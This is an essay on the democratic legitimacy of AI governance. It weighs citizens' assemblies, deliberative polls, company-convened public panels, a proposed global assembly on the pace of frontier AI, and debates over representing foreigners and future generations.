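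The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* explains that a citizens' assembly differs from a consultation of invited stakeholders because its members are chosen by random sampling to reflect the population. Nobody gets a seat because they run a hospital department or a campaign. If 70 of 99 randomly chosen citizens support a rule after hearing the arguments, that is some evidence of what other citizens would think if they had heard them too, whereas the same result among invited stakeholders mostly shows what the organisers' contacts think.

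## Citizens' assemblies and other randomly selected panels

Political scientists use the term "mini-public" for a panel chosen by lot that learns about an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, with about 50 to 150 members according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Mini-publics are meant to include people who wouldn't answer a consultation or join a march, and to give them more time to think than a poll does.

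### How organisers build a panel

Most mini-publics follow roughly these steps:

1. *Invitation by lot.* Organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen households.
2. *Stratified selection.* From the people who accept, they draw a panel at random within quotas, so that it matches the population on things like age, sex, region and education.
3. *Evidence.* Experts and campaigners with different views address the members and answer their questions.
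4. *Facilitated discussion.* Members talk in small groups, with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating.
5. *Vote.* Members vote on recommendations, often by secret ballot.
6. *Report.* The organisers publish the results, and whoever commissioned the panel decides what to do about them.

Organisers often pay members and cover their travel. Without this support, people with spare time and money would have an advantage, as Carnegie UK says they do in ordinary public engagement.

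Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly don't volunteer. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned in 2019, wrote to 30,000 households and got 1,748 volunteers for 110 places, or about one for every 17 letters. This matters if the volunteers differ from everyone else. If 40% of the public is worried about AI, and 6% of worried people accept an invitation but only 3% of the others do, worried people will make up 57% of the volunteers. Quotas for age and region won't fix this if worried people of every age and region are more likely to accept, so Climate Assembly UK also had a quota for how concerned people were about climate change. An AI assembly could do the same for concern about AI, but quotas only correct for differences the organisers ask about.

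Size also affects how well a panel represents the population. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a random panel of 100 people and about 30 for a panel of 11. If 15% of the population belongs to some group, a simple random draw of 11 people will include no one from it about one time in six.

The political scientist James Fishkin invented a variant called the deliberative poll, in which members make no joint recommendations. They fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after the discussions, so researchers can measure how far opinions moved.

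### Why considered opinion might deserve more weight

Fishkin blames the guesswork in ordinary polls on people having little reason to study an issue when one vote almost never decides anything. A member of a small panel has more influence and a whole weekend set aside for the subject. Considered opinion is what people think after they have received balanced information and discussed it. The case for giving it extra weight goes something like this:

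1. What people conclude after hearing the main arguments is a better guide to what they want than what they say without having heard them.
2. A random sample that has heard the arguments shows roughly what the whole public would conclude if it heard them too.
3. So officials should give more weight to the sample's considered opinion than to a poll.

Participants' opinions can change during deliberation. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas commissioned a series of deliberative polls about future power supplies. Across the polls, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose on average from 52% to 84%, and in 1999 the state began requiring more of it. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for four days. Among the Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying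 to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%.

These changes are very large, so a poll can be a poor guide to what people would think with more information. But someone who spends a weekend listening to a skilled speaker with a false theory will probably change their mind too. The first premise is plausible only if the information was balanced, and somebody has to judge whether it was.

The second premise also depends on the panel reaching a clear result. Suppose that 55% of the public would support a licensing law for frontier AI after hearing the arguments. A perfectly random panel of 101 people would back the law about 84% of the time, so two such panels would disagree about 27% of the time. If support were 70%, they would almost never disagree. A government could run two panels with different organisers and be suspicious if their results differed.

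Hélène Landemore goes further than Fishkin, arguing in *Open Democracy* (2020) that randomly chosen citizens could make laws themselves. She relies partly on the claim that diverse groups are good at solving problems and partly on equality, since anyone can be chosen by lottery, while the people who win elections tend to be confident, well connected and fairly rich.

### Whether everyone else should defer

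The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) that powerful mini-publics would take power away from the citizens they are meant to help. Her argument is roughly this:

1. People govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws they live under, or at least have a real chance to change their fellow citizens' minds about them.
2. A panel's members reach their conclusions by hearing and discussing things that other citizens haven't.
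3. If the panel's decision is binding, everyone else has to obey a conclusion that they haven't reached and may reject.
4. So a binding panel asks the public to defer blindly, which isn't self-government.

Fishkin's best evidence supports the objection that the more discussion changes members' opinions, the less those members resemble the public. After the weekend discussions in Texas, the participants still matched the population in age and region, but 84% of them would pay more for renewable energy, and there is no reason to think their neighbours' views had changed.

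Even if a panel's members are similar to the rest of the public, it doesn't follow that everyone else would have agreed with them, because panels are rarely unanimous. If a panel splits 60 to 40 over a pause in AI development, a person who wasn't on it can infer only that they would probably have joined the majority.

Arguing that a citizens' assembly should have authority over AI policy because its members have studied AI is close to the expert/boss fallacy. A hundred citizens who have spent four weekends on AI know more about it than their neighbours do, but that doesn't give them authority over their neighbours, and the same is true of a hundred researchers.

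Landemore's side can point out that people already defer to parliaments whose debates they don't follow, but voters can remove their representatives and can't remove a panel that has finished its work. A better reply is to let the panel propose and the public decide. In 2017, 64% of an Irish citizens' assembly of 99 people voted to allow abortion regardless of the reason. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care that originated in another assembly's recommendations, although the government had changed the wording. These referendums avoid Lafont's problem because all voters could hear the arguments and reject the proposals.

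Lafont welcomes panels that challenge the public instead of replacing it. If 86% of people tell a pollster they want safety standards, and a well-run panel studies a particular standard and rejects it, campaigners don't have to obey the panel, but they ought to explain why it was wrong.

### Democracy without organised power

Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, also political scientists, object instead that many people in AI want democracy without the politics, as Farrell (2025) sums it up in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. Real democracies involve groups struggling over power and resources, and at their best they keep that struggle peaceful and reasonably fair. A mini-public replaces these groups with individuals who have no lasting ties to each other and answer to nobody.

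Farrell borrows from Hanna Pitkin, who compared this kind of representation to a map. A good map gives accurate information about a country, but nobody authorised it to act for the country, and nobody can hold it to account. Officials can also ignore a panel's proposals. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of the 149 proposals after the convention's 150 members had gone home.

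Farrell and Han put more hope in lasting groups such as parties, unions and movements, whose members learn to compromise because they will have to deal with each other again. David Robinson gives a good example in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Surgeons, patients and donor families argued for about ten years over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Not everyone was happy with the result, but most could accept it.

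Among the organised groups that work on AI policy, companies and a few foundations have far more money than anyone else. Most people who will live with the results belong to none of these groups, and a randomly selected panel is one of the few ways to hear from them. Parties and unions can still use a panel's report in their own work. In Ireland, campaigners still had to win the referendum after the citizens' assembly had voted.

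Anyone who gives this reply concedes much to Farrell and Han, because it means that a panel matters only when someone with power acts on its conclusions. Some supporters of public participation make a similar point. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a warning that online participation can produce plenty of engagement but no real influence unless an institution has committed to using the results.

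### Where the experts come back

Random selection keeps experts from packing the panel, but they can still have a lot of influence over it.

Experts and activists usually help to choose the question a panel considers. A panel could be asked how Britain should benefit from AI, how it should make frontier AI safe, or whether it should allow frontier AI at all. The same 100 people would probably write a very different report in each case. Climate Assembly UK was asked how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, a target Parliament had already made law. Members could say they thought the target was a mistake, but the assembly wasn't asked to decide whether to keep it.

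The choice of witnesses matters just as much. An organiser who gives an hour to extinction and ten minutes to biased hiring software has partly decided what members will worry about. Members can usually ask for more evidence, but not from experts they have never heard of. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a panel of 100 citizens who would first spend three months learning about AI from materials compiled by experts in government and industry. They would then choose three constitutions for AI models rather than draft their own, and some of the candidates would come from the frontier companies. A citizen could serve the full two-year term without hearing a serious argument that the companies should stop.

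Funding is another concern. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, of which Parliament paid £120,000 and two foundations paid £200,000 each. One of the foundations was the European Climate Foundation, which funds campaigns for climate action. The assembly might have reached the same conclusions without that grant, but anyone who objects to Open Philanthropy paying for fellows in Senate offices should be at least a little uneasy about it. Finally, people other than the members usually turn the notes from two days of discussion into a report.

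Organisers can reduce these problems by letting companies, safety advocates and people who think both are exaggerating each choose a third of the witnesses and check the briefing papers for errors. Members could also write the recommendations themselves. Experts would still have influence, but members would hear them disagree and have time to question them.

It also helps to give panels suitable work. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept to get it. They could also set limits in advance and review whether decisions were legitimate. These jobs don't normally require members to diagnose a technical emergency. An assembly that meets one weekend a month would be too slow to decide whether to shut down a rogue agent,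 but it could decide beforehand who may do so and on what evidence.

### From advice to binding decisions

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, provide a scale for how much power a company, government or other authority has handed to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars:

- *L0.* The authority decides alone.
- *L1.* The process informs the authority, which chooses the question and interprets the answer as it likes.
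- *L2.* The process produces a decision that takes effect by default, unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance.
- *L3.* The decision is binding.
- *L4.* Binding processes start automatically when some condition is met, so the authority can't avoid one by not calling it.
- *L5.* Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

A higher level isn't always better, because being bound by a badly made decision can be worse than ignoring it. The framework therefore has separate criteria for a panel's quality, including whether it is representative, informed and hard to manipulate. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but it wasn't designed to represent the public.

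The levels measure how much power an authority gives away, not whether it had a right to that power. Anthropic could promise to obey a citizens' panel on how Claude discusses politicians, which would put the panel at L3. But Anthropic couldn't give a panel the right to accept a risk of catastrophe on behalf of people who have never used Claude, because Anthropic doesn't have that right itself. A legislature could delegate such a decision, as Congress delegated some of its power over stockbrokers. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, argue against leaving the matter to governments because regulation is too slow to be enough. That may justify using company panels in the meantime, but it doesn't give them a government's authority.

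### British panels on AI

The People's Panel on AI met alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to JRF's *Let's give people power over AI*, the Sortition Foundation randomly selected 11 people to reflect the country's diversity in age, gender, ethnicity, region, deprivation and familiarity with AI, which is difficult with so few people. Over four days they attended fringe events, questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit by livestream. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI and a larger role for citizens. The government hadn't convened the panel or promised to act on its advice, so the panel didn't reach even L1.

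The Liverpool City Region's Residents' Assembly on Data and AI was more substantial. Residents met for four full days and wrote a charter of 11 principles. The Civic Data Cooperative (2025) judged the assembly very successful and reported that participants were confident the charter broadly reflected local people's feelings. The participants may be right, but a survey of residents who hadn't taken part would be a better test. The charter is at L1 at most, since it gives local bodies principles to consult but doesn't bind them. Rose mentions similar efforts in the United States, namely a civic assembly in Snohomish and panels in Utah.

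Pull The Plug, which co-led the London march of 5 December 2026, makes the most ambitious claim. After the march it invited people to discuss the "democratic people's mandate" arising from what it calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. This appears to be the "AI sitting" of the House of the People, an initiative of the campaign group Assemble. According to PauseAI's *Protest London Feb 2026*, Assemble had joined PauseAI and Pull The Plug in the coalition behind February's march.

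The House of the People advertises its lottery as open to anyone in Britain. Organisers then weight the draw by age, geography, gender, income, ethnicity and disability, which the House of the People compares to a jury. But courts summon jurors whether or not they want to serve, whereas people enter this lottery because they have heard of it and like the idea, and the weighting doesn't cover political opinions.

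The first sitting, in July 2025, wasn't about AI, but it suggests how much self-selection can matter. House of the People's *The People's Charter* reports that more than 1,000 people applied and 85 became members. After three days, over 85% of them agreed on priorities that included taxing wealth, providing universal basic services and cutting ties with Israel. It would be surprising if that many randomly chosen British people agreed on all of this, however long they talked. The organisers had convened the sitting to demand change in the face of "wealth inequality, genocide and climate breakdown", and a facilitator said in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) that citizens' assemblies offered an alternative to "the far-right path", so people who disagreed with those descriptions were unlikely to apply.

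The second sitting, on AI, was due to take place over four days in February 2026. If it recruited people in the same way, its conclusions show officials what volunteers thought after hearing evidence that campaigners had arranged. They are worth reading and probably involved more thought than most petitions, but they aren't a mandate, because the public didn't choose the members or agree to let them decide. Even a perfectly random panel would lack a mandate unless Parliament had given it the power to decide.

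Campaigners also sometimes use the word "assembly" for a meeting of whoever is present. Transformer reports that February's march ended with one, where participants discussed their fears about AI in small groups and organisers welcomed disagreement. These participants had chosen to join the march rather than being randomly selected.

Pull The Plug asks the government to fund binding assemblies and carry out their decisions, which would be L3, and says it will set up its own if the government prefers to listen to lobbyists (*About Us*). But people who want assemblies to have binding power can't claim that the public has asked for them. A petition asking the government to hold an urgent assembly on AI and enact all its recommendations got 85 signatures, when it needed 10,000 for a written response (UK Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*). It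 closed on 24 September 2025 (Parallel Parliament's page of the same title), though perhaps hardly anyone saw it.

### Panels that companies convene

OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would pay teams to develop democratic processes for deciding how AI should behave, and it chose ten from nearly 1,000 applicants. Its announcement suggested questions such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures, and said that the experiments were not, for now, "intended to be binding for decisions". Farrell, who quotes the announcement in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, points out that it left out questions such as who decides on the release of new models and who gets the money. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, writes that she advised the programme and that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

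OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to survey a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said in a conversation published by the ministry that the main idea was that people wanted OpenAI to be more accountable. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes their intended behaviour, where the answers differed from it.

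In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and found it less biased than the standard model in some areas. The company later used one of the public's principles to train a released model. But participants voted on short statements without discussing them with each other, so the exercise was more like an unusually open poll than a mini-public. In 2025, the company had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries, but all of them were already Claude users.

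Meta's Community Forums come closest to Fishkin's model, and his laboratory at Stanford helped run them. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. More than 1,000 people took part in each of two later forums on generative AI. Meta reported that majorities in the 2023 forum thought it acceptable for chatbots to act like humans and to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as they told users. These conclusions are convenient for a company that sells chatbots, though they may also be what most people think.

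| Exercise | Members and format | Question | What followed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 people, four days | What to make of the AI summit and its fringe | Recommendations that nobody had promised to follow | L0 |
| Liverpool assembly | Residents, four days | Principles for data and AI | A charter of 11 principles | L1 at most |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten funded teams | How the public could help set rules for AI | Prototypes with no binding force | L0 to L1 |
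| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 people, online voting | Principles for a chatbot | A research model, and one clause in a released model | Arguably L1 |
| Meta's forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people, online groups | Bullying in virtual reality | Advice to Meta | L1 |
| Meta's AI forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each, online groups | How chatbots should behave | Advice to Meta | L1 |

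Ovadya and colleagues placed Meta's AI forums and Anthropic's exercise at L1, and the other ratings follow from their definitions. They note that Anthropic could have reached L2 by deciding in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. It could have reached L3 by promising to adopt them. Such a promise would have been fairly easy to make on a question about chatbot manners. Instead, Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a handful of outside experts.

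A company can fairly claim that a good panel helped it learn what people want, but not that the public authorised its decisions, since the company chose the subject, paid for the panel and kept the right to ignore it. The same goes for Assemble, which also lacks the company's power to act on what a panel tells it.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. Companies say they can't slow down because their rivals won't, and the American and Chinese governments say the same about each other. Landemore and Tang describe these as two races, one inside the other. The race between countries gives American companies their best argument against regulation at home, so ending it would make the domestic race easier to stop.

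They think both races resemble Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after one. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Trust can determine whether a country slows down, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country gets 10 units of benefit if everyone slows down, 4 if it races, and nothing if it slows down while anyone else races. It should slow down if the chance that all the others will do so is above 40%. If it has one rival, which it thinks is 80% likely to slow down, it should slow down too. If it has five such rivals and they decide independently, the chance that all of them slow down is 0.8^5, or about 33%,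 so it should race. If it thought each of the five was 90% likely to slow down, the chance would be about 59%, and it should slow down even with the same payoffs.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way to verify what everyone is doing and a witness that all sides believe. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do some of the verifying, but the companies engage them and set the thresholds they use, so a rival government has little reason to rely on them. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

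The plan depends on the game being a stag hunt. A government that values winning the race at 12 units will prefer to race even when it's certain that everyone else will slow down. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness can solve without penalties. Landemore and Tang think a lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but a president who considers AI risk a hoax won't value the lead that way unless someone first changes the president's mind about the danger.

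It's also unclear whether rival governments would trust a global citizens' assembly as a witness. In an assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. Washington might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and Beijing might object if most of the experts who briefed the assembly were American. The members couldn't inspect a data center themselves, so they would depend on the evaluators' reports. They could judge those reports honestly and publicly, without owning shares in any of the companies. That could help, but it wouldn't reveal a training run that the evaluators had missed.

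The assembly would have no police, and no government would have to obey it unless it had agreed to. The assembly would set the pace mostly by saying publicly what the pace should be and who was not keeping to it. Landemore had described a similar power a month earlier in her plan for a global constitution for AI. She compared it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for flouting. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. Other governments would have to impose those penalties, though, and many countries that signed the Declaration violate it.

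Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made the case for random selection in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Three years later, time seemed short, so the August plan would begin with something faster. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. Online discussions between people would follow, then local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and finally a global assembly that could replace the earlier results. Landemore suggests that the United Nations convene the global assembly. The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to include citizens' deliberation in international talks on AI.

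The companies whose power is in question would own both the channel for the consultation and the models that summarise the answers. Landemore admits that the consultation's legitimacy would be limited. She also cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average person. She answers that the slower, later stages would correct the fast first stage. But governments and companies could stop after the first stage and announce that humanity had been consulted. To rule that out, they would have to commit to the later stages before they saw any of the answers. That would mean agreeing to L4 on the democracy levels scale, and no panel on AI has so far got past L1.

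## Speaking for foreigners and future generations

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If they held a referendum on frontier AI after six months of balanced debate, every adult voted, and 86% chose strict safety standards, their government would have an excellent mandate from Americans. But the other 96% of humanity, and everyone born later, would have had no vote on how to control companies that are mostly American and could harm people anywhere. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would be one way to hear from people abroad, but it isn't a reason to think anyone owes them a hearing.

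### The all-affected principle

The usual explanation is the all-affected principle, the claim that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a line in the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it might justify giving foreigners a vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

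The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle expands almost without limit. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, sets out his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Whom a decision affects often depends on which option wins, so nobody can list the voters by looking at the outcome.
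3. The list must therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect.
4. Almost any money or time could be spent on something else, so nearly every decision could affect nearly anyone.

Goodin concludes that, at least in principle, virtually everyone should have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

Suppose Congress is deciding whether to delay a new AI model for a year. If it does, patients in India may wait longer for a drug. If it doesn't, criminals may use the model to shut down a hospital in Brazil. Both groups have a large stake in the decision whichever way it goes, so it would be absurd to give the vote only to Indians if the delay passes and only to Brazilians if it fails. People in Malawi also have a stake if Congress could have spent the same afternoon on malaria.

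Goodin admits that a world vote on everything is impractical and suggests looking for the best approximation. Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the all-affected principle because they wanted to know where to draw the boundaries of an electorate. If the ideal electorate includes everyone, the principle can't be used to decide where to draw the boundaries of a smaller one. When a world vote is impossible, a vote in a single town might be a better substitute than a national vote.

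Goodin also thinks it does no harm to include people with nothing at stake, because they will vote at random and cancel each other out. But even random votes can do harm. Suppose 1,000 people live near a proposed data center, 600 of them oppose it and 400 support it, and a million people elsewhere vote by tossing coins. The coin tosses will on average leave one side about 800 votes ahead, so the residents' majority of 200 will prevail only about 58% of the time. Real outsiders also have prejudices and mistaken ideas about their interests, as Lagerspetz points out. If 51% of the million favor data centers, their majority of 20,000 will outweigh the residents' majority of 200.

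Everyone has a stake in a risk of global catastrophe, and showing this doesn't require Goodin's argument. The argument matters more for ordinary AI policy, where including everyone would let distant majorities decide things that hardly concern them.

### Votes for those who must obey

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which a government owes a vote only to the people it can force to obey its laws. Olympe de Gouges used it during the French Revolution when she argued that since women could be executed, they should also be able to enter the legislature. On this view, Kenyans harmed by an American AI policy may deserve compensation, but the United States doesn't owe them a vote because it can't force them to obey its laws.

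This doesn't keep electorates national as neatly as it seems to, because states also make laws for foreigners abroad, as Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*. Examples include laws against counterfeiting a state's currency or planning terrorism. The EU's AI Act also binds American companies that sell models in Europe, although most of their staff can't vote in European elections.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as coercion. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, argues that border controls are democratically legitimate only if the foreigners subject to them have a right to take part in making them. David Miller replies in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that preventing people from doing something differs from coercing them and needn't undermine their autonomy. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut every foreign national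 off from Anthropic's two best models but left them free to use other products. By Miller's reasoning, it probably owed them no vote, though that conclusion is harder to defend if one accepts Abizadeh's argument.

The all-subjected principle has an odd implication for catastrophes. If an American company's model might kill people in Nairobi, it's hard to believe that they have no claim to be heard merely because no American official has ever told them what to do. But a right to be heard doesn't have to include a vote. Fung and Gray describe weaker versions of the all-affected principle, on which people might get a right to speak, or decision-makers might have to review the effects on them. The principle could also serve as a warning that something has probably gone wrong when a decision badly harms people who had no influence over it, even if the remedy isn't to give them a vote. This seems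 the most plausible version for AI. Foreigners have a claim to some influence over American AI policy, but that doesn't give them, or anyone who speaks for them, authority over it.

People who don't exist yet can't influence decisions. Lagerspetz leaves them out of the all affected principle because they can't take part in a decision or authorise anyone to do so for them. Appointing someone to speak for their interests might lead to a better decision, but future people wouldn't be exercising a right. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, makes the stranger claim that we can't affect people several generations from now at all, so the principle doesn't require us to include them.

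Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that a policy can't make people worse off if they wouldn't exist without it. A law that slows AI for ten years, for example, will change where people work and whom they meet, and so eventually who is born. Someone who exists in 2200 only because of that law can't complain that it made them worse off. Parfit thought it could still be wrong to leave future people a ruined world, and nearly everyone agrees, but then the wrong can't consist in having denied them a vote.

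### Speaking for people who never asked

Advocates and companies often speak for people who can't vote on AI policy. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", although the public never appointed it to that role. The Economist once asked "Who elected Oxfam?", and political theorists have since tried to work out when someone unelected can represent others.

Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) treats representation as a kind of claim, made to an audience, that the speaker or someone else stands for some group. Elected politicians make such claims too. A senator who says that working families are frightened of AI is claiming something that no election confirmed. The person making the claim also partly invents the group. When PauseAI and OpenAI talk about humanity, they mean the same eight billion people, but PauseAI describes them as potential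 victims and OpenAI describes them as potential customers.

For Saward, a claim is democratically acceptable, for the time being, if there is evidence that enough of the people it concerns accept it under reasonable conditions. They need to be able to hear the claim and its rivals, and to reject it. An advocate who claims to speak for the world's illustrators could meet this standard, since illustrators can object loudly when someone misrepresents them. The standard is much harder to meet for someone who claims to speak for humanity. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), and silence from people who have never heard a claim doesn't count as acceptance. Future people can never accept or reject what is said for them today. Ministers and donors end up judging the claim instead of the people it is about.

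Laura Montanaro, whose 2018 book takes the Economist's question as its title, defends self-appointed representatives who meet two conditions. The representatives must give a political presence to people whose interests are affected, especially those who would otherwise have none. Those people must also be able to authorise the representatives and hold them to account, which they can do without elections by joining, leaving or publicly objecting. A group that speaks for Kenyan workers who label data for AI companies could meet both conditions if the workers can join it and publicly object to what it does.

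A safety group that speaks for future people may well satisfy Montanaro's first condition, because hardly anyone else in policy discussions will mention them. It can't satisfy the second, because if it badly misrepresents them, only its living members and donors can punish it, and they may like what it is saying.

Jennifer Rubenstein's *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007) starts from the problem that weak people can't sanction strong ones, so ordinary accountability fails them. She calls the second-best option surrogate accountability, in which a third party sets standards, gathers information or imposes sanctions on behalf of the weak. For example, a donor might cut off an aid agency that mistreats refugees. Rubenstein thinks surrogate accountability should be judged by its own standards, and that it is usually worse than letting the weak hold the strong to account themselves.

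Surrogate accountability suits advocates for future people better than representation does, because a surrogate doesn't have to claim to know what its beneficiaries would say. If a company promises to test a model and then doesn't, an outside group can expose this on behalf of everyone the model might harm, including people in 2200. Most such groups can only embarrass the company and have to leave real penalties to courts and regulators. This limit is good, because nobody has authorised the groups to act. Refugees may eventually be able to complain about a donor that acted on their behalf, but today's advocates will be dead before people in 2200 can hold them to account.

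Advocates would therefore do better to argue, with reasons, that a policy would harm future people than to report what future people want. The *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, mostly takes the first approach. It complains that few decisions about AI face democratic deliberation internationally. Anyone can check that argument, and the centre's name adds nothing to it, because future generations had no part in choosing the centre to speak for them.

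### Who defines a catastrophe

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on catastrophic risk at British universities, criticised their field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They called its most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that technology will transform humanity, the view that more happy lives make the world better, and the view that the far future matters most. They thought that few people outside the field held all three beliefs, and that tying the study of humanity's survival to them was undemocratic.

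The beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. By that definition, it could be an existential catastrophe if everyone settled forever for a peaceful life with modest technology, though many people would find that life pleasant. A poll that finds the public worried about extinction doesn't show that the public also worries about losing this potential.

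If almost nothing is as bad as losing the far future, extreme measures start to look reasonable. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance to stop individuals from destroying civilisation with some future technology. Cremer and Kemp worried that governments could misuse such ideas. They wanted the field to recruit people with other views and to put its policy recommendations through democratic procedures. They later reported that senior colleagues had privately worried about losing funding if they criticised the movement's leading figures.

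The complaint is older than the AI safety movement. Around 2000, physicists assessed whether a new particle collider in New York might destroy the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the acceptable risk depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists were consulted. Those standards might not represent the views of the public or of experts on risk. They matter because a one-in-50-million risk, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, comes to 120 expected deaths, while counting unborn generations gives a vastly bigger number. Expertise in particle physics doesn't help anyone choose between those figures.

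Cremer and Kemp are right that a small, like-minded group shouldn't choose the world's definition of catastrophe alone. But their objection is much weaker against someone who says only that AI might kill most living people. People don't have to be utilitarians or want to settle other galaxies to care about that. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* likewise holds that one needn't be a longtermist to worry about the largest risks. An unrepresentative group can also be correct about the danger, so its critics have to examine its evidence as well as its membership.

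Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a related criticism for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the social effects of automated decisions. They think extreme optimism and extreme pessimism have both polarised the debate, and they want it to focus on who is accountable for AI rather than on abstractions such as superintelligence. They say they also take long-term risks seriously. Their strongest point is about responsibility. A warning that humanity faces a risk doesn't show a regulator which company to contact, unlike a report that a particular company released a system without testing it.

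Still, the two concerns often lead to the same rules. Incident reports, outside audits and legal liability would help someone wrongly accused of fraud by a welfare algorithm, and would also help detect a dangerous frontier model. The concerns conflict over money and attention, and over risks that have no victim yet. A system that holds people accountable only after someone has been harmed will work badly for disasters that happen only once.

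### The longtermist defence

Longtermists, who think that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, can answer that critics have the democratic problem backwards:

1. Future people matter as much as present people.
2. There could be far more of them.
3. They can't vote, lobby or march, so politicians have little reason to protect them.
4. Present voters are therefore only a small part of the people whose interests are at stake, and a majority of them may neglect the rest.
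5. So somebody should speak for future people, even if present voters haven't asked anyone to.

This is a good argument for speaking. Nobody needs a mandate to point out that a group is missing, and people who spoke up for slaves or children were often unrepresentative too. The argument also shows that even a unanimous electorate can decide at someone else's expense, which is easy to miss when appealing to public opinion.

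The argument runs into difficulties when it is used to justify more than speaking. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save 100 million lives in expectation. With numbers this large, almost any policy can pass a cost-benefit test. If a minister thinks that banning protests against a safety agency would reduce the risk by that amount, the ban appears to be worth 100 million lives.

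Nobody can measure a change of 10^-8 in the probability of extinction, so an opponent can claim an equal change in the opposite direction. A company could claim that faster AI would cut the extinction risk from pandemics by the same amount. By the same reasoning, scrapping every safety rule would also be worth 100 million lives. Officials can't use an argument that supports both policies equally well to choose between them. But whoever is already in charge can use it as a powerful excuse, and future people can't contradict them.

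Longtermists generally reject such conclusions. William MacAskill, one of the best known, warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) against violating people's rights for the sake of good consequences. Such limits help only if they apply even when the calculated benefits are very large. Advocates can also make their case without counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify strict safety rules to present voters on the basis of the risk to them and their children.

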